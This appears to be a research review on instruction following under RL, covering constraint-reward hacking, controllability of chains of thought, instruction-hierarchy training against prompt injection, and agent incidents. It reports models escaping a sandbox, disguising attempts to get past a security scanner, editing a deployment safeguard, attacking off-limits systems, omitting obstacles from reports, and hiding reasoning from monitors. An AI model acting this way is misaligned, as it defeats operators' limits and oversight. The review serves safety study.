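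| Training | Constraint satisfaction on IFBench | Response quality (1–10) | Measures improved on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 | – |
| Reward for constraints only | 44.93 | 2.96 | 14 of 45 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 | 40 of 45 |

Some loss of quality is unavoidable under a strict constraint, because the judge compares the response with a good answer written without the constraint. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had already met the constraints before training, so it didn't need to give a worse answer to pass. For example, one prompt asked what a piece of code does and forbade using any word more than five times. The original model gave a short explanation that met the rule. After training on constraints alone, the model answered only "config", which also meets the rule.

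The damage was greatest for IFBench's constraints on words, such as limits on repetition. Constraint satisfaction also rose most in this category, and responses became much shorter. In the earlier study, Tülu 3 made its largest gain in the same category, from 7.0 to 48.1. Some of that gain, which looked like the clearest case of transfer, may have come from responses with very little content.

### How CALIF protects the answer

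CALIF still checks the constraints with a program. It scores the answer itself by the probability the original model would give the response if the prompt contained only the request. "config" is an unlikely reply to a request to explain some code, so it gets a low score.

Rewarding high probability alone doesn't work. In a test on Qwen3-1.7B, the average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and responses became repetitive because repeated phrases are easy to predict. The quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

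CALIF therefore sets a lower and an upper limit for each prompt. Before training, the original model answers the prompt once with the constraint and once without it. CALIF then scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, given the request without the constraint. The answer written with the constraint usually scores lower, so its score is the lower limit and the other answer's score is the upper limit. During training, a response that meets at least one constraint gets a bonus of 0.1 if its score falls between the limits. Below the lower limit it gets the ordinary constraint reward, and above the upper limit it gets nothing. The bonus is small, but like DeepSeek's language reward, it can determine which responses GRPO reinforces when they are otherwise equal.

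Both limits are necessary. Without the lower one, Qwen3-1.7B met constraints on 43% of prompts, but quality fell to 2.16. Without the upper one, quality fell to 3.51. Making the KL penalty 50 times larger instead kept quality at its starting level, but constraint satisfaction rose by less than one point.

With answer quality protected, the average gain on IFBench was 7.7 points instead of 18. PARIF, whose reward also includes quality, raised Qwen3-8B's score by 8 points, while Light-IF, whose RL reward leaves quality out, raised Qwen3-32B's by 20. This comparison is rough because the models and training differ, but it suggests that a large rise on IFBench shouldn't count as repaired instruction following until the quality of the answers has also been checked.

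### Requirements that no program can check

The three other benchmarks in this study, AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, test general instruction following better than IFBench because they cover requirements such as style, meaning and usefulness as well as format. Rewarding only constraints made most of the 45 results worse. The share of AdvancedIF prompts on which Qwen3-1.7B met every criterion fell from 18.1% to 12.4%. Four of the 14 improvements were on ComplexBench's format measure, which is closest to what was graded in training.

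The weak structural view predicts this result, with the reward given for meeting constraints instead of for correct answers. The model improved at what the reward measured but got worse at much of the rest. Models did better in thinking mode, which accounted for nine of the 14 improvements, and Qwen3-4B with thinking improved on six of its nine measures.

CALIF's 40 improvements point the other way. Its reward uses only the checking programs and the original model's probabilities, so it doesn't grade style, meaning or usefulness. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B rose to 19.3% on AdvancedIF, and Tülu 3 rose from 27.7% to 32.9%. Training on checkable constraints can therefore help with ungraded requirements, provided the reward doesn't also encourage empty answers. These models have at most 8 billion parameters, and many of the gains are only a few points, so the result supports a limited form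 of the strong transient view.

### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Developers' instruction-following stages mostly grade the answer, so the chain of thought is a harder test of whether that training transfers. *ReasonIF* pairs each of 300 mathematics and science questions with one of six instructions about the reasoning: use a given language, stay within a word limit, end with a fixed disclaimer, write in JSON (a structured data format), use only capital letters, or avoid commas. The researchers tested six open models on the same questions twice, applying the instruction first to the chain of thought and then to reasoning written out in the visible response.

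On average, the models followed the instructions in 57.3% of responses but only 15.6% of chains of thought. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 scored highest on both, at 78.7% and about 25%. The instructions and questions were the same in both cases, so the ability to format text correctly can't explain the gap.

Some of the compliance in the chains was probably accidental. Fourteen of the 52 language prompts require English, so a model that always reasons in English would pass 27% of them. The researchers set the word limits so that a model ignoring them would still comply about 20% of the time. At those rates, a model that ignored every instruction could score about 8% overall. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 11%.

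DeepSeek-R1 complied with every language instruction but never with instructions to reason in JSON or capital letters. This may be because DeepSeek had rewarded R1 for keeping its chain of thought in one language. If so, R1 followed instructions about the property of its chain of thought that training had rewarded, and very few others. *ReasonIF* did not test this explanation, and R1's exposure to many languages may also have helped.

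Compliance was lower on harder questions. For each model, the researchers compared its accuracy on the five sources of questions with its compliance on them, and the correlation averaged 0.78. It remained positive after they controlled for the length of the reasoning, so length doesn't fully explain the pattern. But each correlation is based on only five data points. Telling a model that its reasoning had broken the instruction and letting it try again raised compliance by 16.6 points on average. Much of this gain was on word limits, because models often reasoned more briefly the second time.

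The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on its own chains of thought, rewritten to follow the instructions. With 238 examples, compliance rose from 0.11 to 0.27 and accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.73, which could be noise. With 715 more examples, compliance reached 0.44 and accuracy fell to 0.68, a loss that is probably real. The researchers attribute it to overfitting, since the training prompts came from a different source than the test questions. Fine-tuning on examples has lowered other abilities in similar experiments, so this result doesn't show that following instructions while reasoning inherently makes the reasoning worse.

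### Training on six reasoning instructions and testing on three others

*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* tests transfer more directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on *ReasonIF*'s six instructions, then tested it on three new ones: writing a draft answer between tags while reasoning, dividing the reasoning into labelled parts, and comparing two approaches before choosing one. They compared five training methods, two of which use edits. Those two train the model only on the corrected words, and the average correction is shorter than two tokens. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, given here without any reasoning instruction. All scores are percentages.

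| Training | Six trained instructions | Three new instructions | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| Imitating its own corrected chains in full | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| Imitating GPT-5's responses | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| GRPO with a reward for compliance | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Edits from a fixed set | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Edits renewed during training | 97 | 34 | 59 |

This is better evidence of general instruction following than the rise on IFBench, because the new instructions have less in common with the trained ones. Avoiding commas, for example, gives a model no practice in comparing two approaches. GRPO rewarded compliance with only the six trained instructions, yet compliance with the new ones rose from 2% to 30%. The model seems to have learned, at least in part, that it should follow instructions about its reasoning.

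How well this lesson transferred depended heavily on the method. Full imitation and the fixed set of edits used the same chains of thought, but scored 5% and 68% on the new instructions. Renewing the edits during training gave the best score on the trained instructions but only half the transfer of the fixed set. The researchers suggest that the renewed edits increasingly targeted the model's remaining errors on the six trained instructions. The scores for GRPO and renewed edits varied by about 10 points between runs, so the small difference between them on the new instructions is weak evidence that either transfers better.

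The best transfer came with a four-point drop in mathematics, compared with an 18-point drop from imitating GPT-5. The smaller drop could be partly chance, but these results don't establish that broad repair leaves problem solving unaffected.

In a second experiment on answers, the gains from training did not transfer to other types of constraint. The researchers taught the model to draft a response, review it against the constraint and revise it, using only three types of IFEval constraint. With this procedure, accuracy on single constraints rose from 85% to 96% for those types but fell slightly, from 93% to 91%, for others. There was little room for improvement on the other types, but the model was also bad at finding its mistakes. It flagged and revised only 18% of the drafts that broke a constraint, though 62% of those revisions succeeded. A model that reliably follows an instruction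 to check its work may still miss errors.

### Why developers may not want controllable reasoning

Low compliance in the chain of thought isn't necessarily a failure of repair. OpenAI measures chain-of-thought controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, and treats a low score as desirable. It uses automated monitors to check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and a model that can keep certain words out of its reasoning on request might also be able to hide a plan from the monitors.

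*ReasonIF* argues the opposite, that reasoning in a requested format or language is easier to audit. Both arguments are about oversight but assume different threats. An auditor who wants reasoning in Spanish benefits from a model that can control how it reasons, as long as the model doesn't use that ability to conceal something.

OpenAI's CoT-Control test has more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain keywords or use only lowercase letters. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI compares chains of thought of similar length, because longer ones are harder to control. Among chains of about 5,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instruction in 1.3%, GPT-5.5 in 0.4% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 0.7%. GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model than Sol, scored about as low as the earlier models. Controllability may therefore increase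 with size, but one pair of models isn't enough to distinguish the effect of size from that of training. OpenAI said it was still investigating why Sol's score had risen.

OpenAI found that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was better able than Sol to control its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The trade news site Forkast reports a rise in controllability from 16.1% to 60.9%. Its 16.1% for Sol is far above the 1.3% in OpenAI's earlier report, so the two sets of figures can't be on the same scale. OpenAI says that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based mostly on tests in which the model was told to do so. It describes keeping reasoning monitorable as a core research goal.

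Controllability has tended to rise in OpenAI's recent models. If more reasoning RL steadily made models less responsive to instructions, controllability should tend to fall in newer models that have had more of this training. The rise is only weak evidence against the structural view, because these reports don't isolate the effect of RL, and other parts of training may have raised controllability.

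A developer's reasons for not grading the chain of thought don't affect whether instruction following learned elsewhere transfers to it. Little of it transferred in the models that *ReasonIF* tested. But a model's scores would mean something different if its developer had also taught it that a user's instructions don't govern its reasoning. GPT-5.5 often debated in its chain of thought whether it should obey a user's instructions about its reasoning, so some of its failures may reflect a learned rule about whom to obey rather than an inability to comply.

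Developers who want to keep reasoning hard to control may find it difficult to make exceptions for operators. Training Qwen3-32B on six harmless instructions made it much more likely to follow three others. Rewarding a model for reasoning in the operator's language might also make it better at keeping revealing words out of its reasoning, though none of these experiments tested for that.

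## Operator control over more capable models: predictions and agent behaviour

Most operators care less about how a model formats its reasoning than whether it stays within limits. An operator may want an agent to leave certain files alone, report results only to a private channel or ask before spending money. More capable models work for longer with less supervision, so breaking a limit can do more damage before anyone notices.

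### Where each view expects failures

The transient view predicts that newer models with fuller training pipelines will follow limits better, and that a type of failure will become rare once developers discover it and start grading for it. The strong form of this view predicts that the improvement will extend to limits nobody graded, including on tasks much longer than those in training.

The structural view predicts that models will mostly break limits that stop them from completing a task, rather than instructions such as a rule about how to greet customers. These failures should be more common on hard tasks, because a model that can easily finish within the limit gains little by breaking it. The view also predicts that general training in following instructions will not remove them.

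If the structural view is right, models should also fail more often on longer tasks. But they would do so anyway, because longer tasks give them more time to fail. A model with a constant 1% chance of breaking a limit in each hour of work will break at least one in 1% of one-hour tasks and about 14% of 15-hour tasks. Only an hourly failure rate that rises during the task would support the structural view.

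As with word limits, both views expect a graded failure to become rarer, so limits that no grader covers are the better test.

### How many violations a grader has to catch

A repair stage can only penalize the violations its grader detects. A program can detect every answer that exceeds a word limit, but not every way an agent might exceed its authority.

Suppose training scores a run 1 if the model completes the task and the grader notices no violation, and 0 otherwise. The model completes the task with probability p if it keeps the limit and q if it breaks it, and the grader catches a violation with probability d. Keeping the limit then earns p on average, and breaking it earns q × (1 − d). Training favours keeping the limit only if

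d > 1 − p/q

A developer can also punish violations by giving a caught run a score of −c. The condition then becomes

d > (q − p) / (q + c)

| Success within the limit (p) | Success when breaking it (q) | Detection needed if a caught run scores 0 | Detection needed if a caught run scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 5% | 3% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% | 14% |
| 1% | 50% | 98% | 33% |

The second row uses the accuracy figures from the earlier example of a 500-word limit. The third row is closer to the case of an agent that can hardly solve its problem by permitted means. Unless the grader catches at least 98% of violations, training without a penalty makes the model more likely to break the limit. Imperfect grading alone can therefore concentrate failures on hard tasks, as the structural view predicts.

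A penalty makes the requirement much easier to meet, but graders also flag runs that contain no violation. If the penalty for a false alarm is larger than the reward for success, the model can learn to give up on hard tasks or refuse them. The formula also treats all violations as equally visible, but in practice a penalty discourages visible violations while hidden ones still increase the model's reward.

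### Training a model on whose instruction wins

An operator's limits often compete with other people's instructions. OpenAI ranks messages by source, with the system message first, then the developer's, then the user's, and finally the output of tools such as web search. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express this instruction hierarchy as a rule for narrowing down the acceptable responses. If B is the set of responses that the higher-ranked messages allow, and C is the set that the next message allows, then

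new B = B ∩ C if the two sets overlap, and B if they don't

If the system message requires valid JSON and the user asks for French, the model can follow both instructions by writing the JSON's text values in French. It should ignore a user's request for plain prose, because no response can be both plain prose and valid JSON.

The team, mostly at OpenAI, used RL to train GPT-5-Mini, a small reasoning model, to apply this rule. Each task has a simple high-ranked instruction, such as to include the word "kiwi" or never to reveal a PIN, and a program that checks the response. The researchers kept the instructions easy so that failures would come from mishandling the conflict, not from a lack of skill. A second model writes the conflicting message. It tests each attempt on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises it, within a fixed budget, based on whether GPT-5-Mini still followed the high-ranked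 instruction, so the attacks get harder to resist as training goes on.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests of the hierarchy | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Conversations where system and user conflict | 84 | 95 |
| Conversations where system and developer conflict | 86 | 86 |
| Tutor that may give hints but not the answer | 96 | 99 |
| OpenAI's test of malicious instructions in tool output | 44 | 100 |
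| AIME 2024 | 93 | 94 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 71 | 66 |
| User preference score | 46 | 40 |

In training, only programs graded these conflicts, but many of the tests need another model as a judge. The tutoring test, for example, closely resembles the tutoring service's ban on finished solutions. The tutoring score also had little room to rise, so the gain in conversations between system and user is better evidence of transfer. Guo and colleagues also put a safety policy in the system message and found that unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% before training to 0.7% after it. Operators need written policies to work, and the same kind of policy had more effect on the trained model.

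The losses in chat quality are small, but other models also gave worse answers after training on constraints. The researchers also foresaw that a model could cheat the grader by refusing everything, since it would then never reveal a PIN. They therefore added harmless requests that look forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure. The repair worked well because of these requests. Without them, the average score on the hierarchy tests rose slightly, to 95.7, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0 to 83.1, and helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77.3 to 61.3.

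The team paid 127 people to refine attacks that made the models break the rules, with a shared bounty that was usually $510 for each combination of model and task type. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and still succeeded in 11.7% against the trained one, or 7.1% when it also checked its own output for violations. An attacker model trained against the repaired model found more successful attacks as its training continued.

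Repeating the high-ranked instruction after the user's message made the original GPT-5-Mini more likely to follow it but slightly reduced the model's capability. After training, the same reminder helped little and reduced capability more. This fits the earlier evidence that reminders recover an ability the model has but doesn't use, since training had left less of that ability unused.

These results favour the transient view for conflicts between messages, but they hardly test the structural view's main prediction. The tasks were easy by design and the reward depended only on following the higher-ranked rule, so GPT-5-Mini never had to choose between obeying a limit and solving a hard problem.

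### Models that barely follow the system message

Without such training, models may rarely obey a system message that conflicts with the user's request. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, tested three Llama and Qwen models on prompts in which the system and the user made incompatible demands, such as an answer in English and an answer in French. The models obeyed the system message in 4.3% to 17.8% of cases. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, had both the highest and lowest rates. On some prompts, the researchers added a statement to the system message that the model must always follow the constraint, which raised compliance to between 9% and 32%.

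Social cues influenced the models more than the official ranking did. When both demands came from the user and one was attributed to an impressive source, such as a chief executive, the models followed that one in 31% to 61% of cases.

Zeng and colleagues then changed the models' internal values during prompt processing, without changing the weights. They amplified the system instruction and weakened the user's wherever the user's had more influence on the first word of the answer. Compliance rose to as much as 92%. The models' ability to comply is unsurprising, since answering in English is easy, but the size of the increase suggests that they had mostly not learned whom to obey.

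These 2024 chat models had not gone through long reasoning training, so reasoning RL can't have caused the weakness. An operator who finds that a reasoning model doesn't follow the system message needs to know whether the chat version followed it any better.

### A model that posted in the wrong place

Agents can break limits in more consequential ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods and used internally on a limited basis. In one task, the model's instructions were to find a faster way to train a small language model and to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The task used a public benchmark whose instructions are to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions instead. It spent an hour finding a way out of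 its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly.

Under OpenAI's hierarchy, text from a public benchmark should never override the people who set the task. Guo and colleagues trained models to resist such overrides, although their tasks were short and easy. Earlier models gave up on the public submission when they couldn't escape the sandbox, so their better record may be due more to weaker skills than to closer adherence to the instruction.

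In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its next one to get past the scanner, and it stated this purpose in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. The case closely matches the structural prediction, because the limit was keeping the model from a solution. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a grader that judges single actions would probably have missed the violation.

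OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can stop it. When the company replayed earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were all low severity. OpenAI saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after restoring access. The transient view predicts this kind of improvement once developers start grading a failure. But the monitor can stop a run before it does harm, so the lack of serious incidents doesn't show how much the model itself had changed.

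### Tests in which GPT-6 Astra kept limits better

Unlike *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives failure rates. They cover the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests of refusals, warnings and off-limits services ran at the highest reasoning effort. The figures are percentages of runs, except in the last row, which gives percentages of tasks.

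| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retried or got round an action that a safety reviewer had refused | 5 | 0 |
| Worked round a warning or access barrier | 64 | 19 |
| Attacked an off-limits service during a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4 | 0 |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52 | 0 |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in office software | 18.8 | 3.4 |
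| The same, with a written policy on when to ask the user | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Drew a serious misbehaviour flag in simulated coding work | 0.135 | 0.063 |

OpenAI wrote the first two tests after Astra finished training, so the model can't have trained on them. The third followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a cyber evaluation and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during Astra's training on other tasks, but built no training tasks to imitate this test. Astra's score of zero therefore suggests that the effect of this training carried over to a limit nobody had stated, as the strong transient view predicts.

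Greater ability can't explain that result, because a more capable model should be better at attacking the off-limits service. Astra also solved only 1.3% of these problems by permitted means, so the limit did hinder it.

The office tests measure steerability most directly, because OpenAI ran them with and without a written instruction. The instruction cut Sol's unwanted outcomes by more than half, and its unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. It made little difference for Astra, mainly because Astra had few failures to prevent. Data leaks stayed at about 4% with or without the instruction.

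The last row comes from 54,218 past coding tasks at OpenAI, which the company replayed with simulated tools. Astra drew 34 serious flags and Sol 73, a difference too large to be chance. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to deploy an emergency change from an unreviewed branch of the code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception and tried again. OpenAI attributes such cases to overeagerness and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol did, although most other kinds of flag were rarer.

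The remaining failures still look structural, since models mostly overstepped to get a task done, but failures became much less frequent within one generation. If training can reduce the tendency this much, developers can manage it even if it is in some sense inherent.

### A simulated test with the opposite result

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than Sol. It gave the models difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool and website, so no real system was at risk. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block harmful cyber activity. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed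 an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI concluded that unsanctioned attack activity was more frequent than in previous OpenAI models.

A completed attack requires skill as well as willingness, so the increase is weaker support for the structural view than it looks. Suppose both models tried to attack in 40% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%. The completion rates would be about 6% and 29%, even though both models broke the limit equally often.

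Astra is better at hacking than Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. But skill is probably only part of the explanation, because AISI found that Astra also carried out other unsanctioned activity more often than the older models.

The instructions affected the results far more than the choice of model AISI tested. OpenAI's system card describes a version of the test in which Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was in bounds. After AISI ruled the internet out more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). The 29.2% in the later report presumably comes from a different version of the test.

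Editing the instruction cut violations from 12% to 0.4%, which is a sign of good steerability. Most of the violations broke a limit that the instructions didn't state, so it is misleading to say they happened "despite being told not to". This is somewhat reassuring for operators, but two attacks in 1,000 or even 10,000 runs could matter if they reached real systems. Operators also can't write down every limit, so control depends partly on whether a model infers the obvious ones.

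This result is hard to reconcile with Astra's zero on the off-limits service, where the limit was also unstated. However, that test used only two planted services in one kind of exercise, a limitation noted in the system card. Astra may have learned to leave the infrastructure around an exercise alone without learning the same restraint about the internet. If so, the repair extended to limits that resemble the graded ones but was weaker for other limits, which is closer to the weak structural view than to the strong transient one.

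Astra may also have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. Its reasoning often mentioned the possibility and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulated environment. If it attacked only targets it had correctly identified as fake, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. AISI doesn't rely on this interpretation, because models from other developers had wrongly dismissed real systems as simulated before acting against them.

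### Failing to notice a limit and overriding it

A model may break an instruction because it lost track of it, which calls for better memory or a reminder, or it may consider the instruction and break it anyway, in which case a reminder may do nothing. The strong form of the structural view is mainly about the second kind of failure, but most published failure rates combine the two.

OpenAI found evidence of the first kind. Its models retained instructions less well over long runs, and training a model to retain them kept it within its instructions for longer. This loss of instructions can grow with task length even if the reward never favoured breaking limits.

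In a group of AISI test runs that were especially likely to produce violations, Astra considered the scope of the exercise in its chain of thought every time and often attacked outside targets anyway, so inattention does not explain the attacks. Astra frequently asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably wasn't written by a person. A human contractor might have read the reply the same way, although a careful one would have waited for an answer from a person.

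The case falls between misunderstanding and defiance. Astra registered that it might not have permission and went ahead with the task. Rewarding task completion would encourage this behaviour whenever the grader accepts the result, so the case fits the structural account of the mechanism better than it fits simple forgetting. The two attacks under explicit instructions are better candidates for real overriding, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

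A missing instruction can complicate the count, as it did in an earlier incident at AISI. In August 2026, AISI reported 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation with real internet access. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs, was responsible for 17 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in 35, was responsible for the other two, both in a single run. The prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. But OpenAI explains that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet, and AISI considers this a possible contributing cause.

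Willison points out that AISI had deliberately provided internet access and disabled the developers' filters, so he finds the attacks unsurprising. That is a fair criticism of the safeguards, but it doesn't excuse the models, since an agent told to attack certain networks should infer that it may not attack others. Still, the incident is little evidence of whether either model would have ignored an explicit ban.

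AISI's broader figures on cheating don't separate overriding an instruction from misunderstanding it. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes in its cyber evaluations, and that Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. AISI counted any action that served the task's goal but was out of scope or explicitly prohibited. To separate the two, AISI would have to publish the rate for explicitly prohibited actions alone and check in each case whether the model's reasoning mentioned the ban.

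### The withdrawn GPT-6.1 and its successor

In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its next model after Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI's statement gave no failure rates, so GPT-6.1 may have been worse than Astra, or the company may have raised its standard after a summer of incidents.

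OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's summary of its safety tests, in which the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also says that documents from GPT-6.2 follow the user's directions more closely, so ordinary instruction following may have improved while respect for limits stayed about the same.

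A replacement within two months shows that a developer can respond quickly to such a failure, but not that training solved the problem, because OpenAI has also relied on controls outside the model. Bloomberg reports that the company resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access.

According to thezvi, similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading and the challenge grows as models improve. The claim that the challenge grows is persuasive, because operators will give a more capable model longer and riskier work, and a steady failure rate on an old test could then mean more violations in practice. Whether tests become more misleading depends on how often models recognise that they are being tested, and GPT-6.2 showed more signs of this than its predecessor.

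### Why the incidents don't identify the cause

No incident isolates the effect of reasoning RL. OpenAI says it worked on Astra's alignment at stages ranging from choosing pre-training data to grading RL, but it hasn't published the full training recipe or scores from between the stages. Astra's improvement over Sol could therefore have come from any of these changes. For the same reason, nobody can attribute the attacks in AISI's test to rewards for correct answers.

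Models from different companies have behaved similarly, which makes it less likely that the cause is peculiar to one company's training methods. Help Net Security reports that, besides the case at AISI, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during Anthropic's own cyber evaluations. But these companies probably share many methods, and all the models were working on tasks that reward breaking into computers. An agent that handles invoices may almost never encounter a comparable incentive.

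The tests were also designed to find failures. OpenAI selected the hardest hacking problems for its test of off-limits services, and AISI modelled its simulation on attacks that had already happened. The violation rates can show that a model is capable of a violation and help compare models under the same conditions, but they don't estimate how often an operator will see one. Neither test included matched easy problems, so the results don't show whether difficulty itself made the models break limits.

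A model may have a low rate of misbehaviour in a test because it recognises the test. In the simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Recognition therefore probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, unless Astra often recognised the test without writing so. In its own tests, the research group Apollo found awareness in 41% to 51% of Astra's runs, depending on reasoning effort, and it doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour there as substantial evidence.

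According to the system card, Astra's control over its chain of thought, mentioned earlier, increased during RL itself, and by more than in previous models, though OpenAI is fairly confident that this training put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. This is slightly stronger evidence against the structural view than the rise alone, but OpenAI's RL presumably rewards much more than correct answers, and the company doesn't yet know what caused the increase.

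A developer could get a clearer answer by comparing existing checkpoints from just before and just after a stage of reasoning RL. It would give both the same agent tasks with an explicit limit. Some tasks would be easy to complete within the limit, some would be hard, and for others the limit would be irrelevant to success. If violations rose after reasoning RL only on the tasks that were hard to complete within the limit, selection would be the likely cause. The developer would also need to count attempted violations as well as successful ones, because the later checkpoint might succeed at more violations simply by being more skilled.
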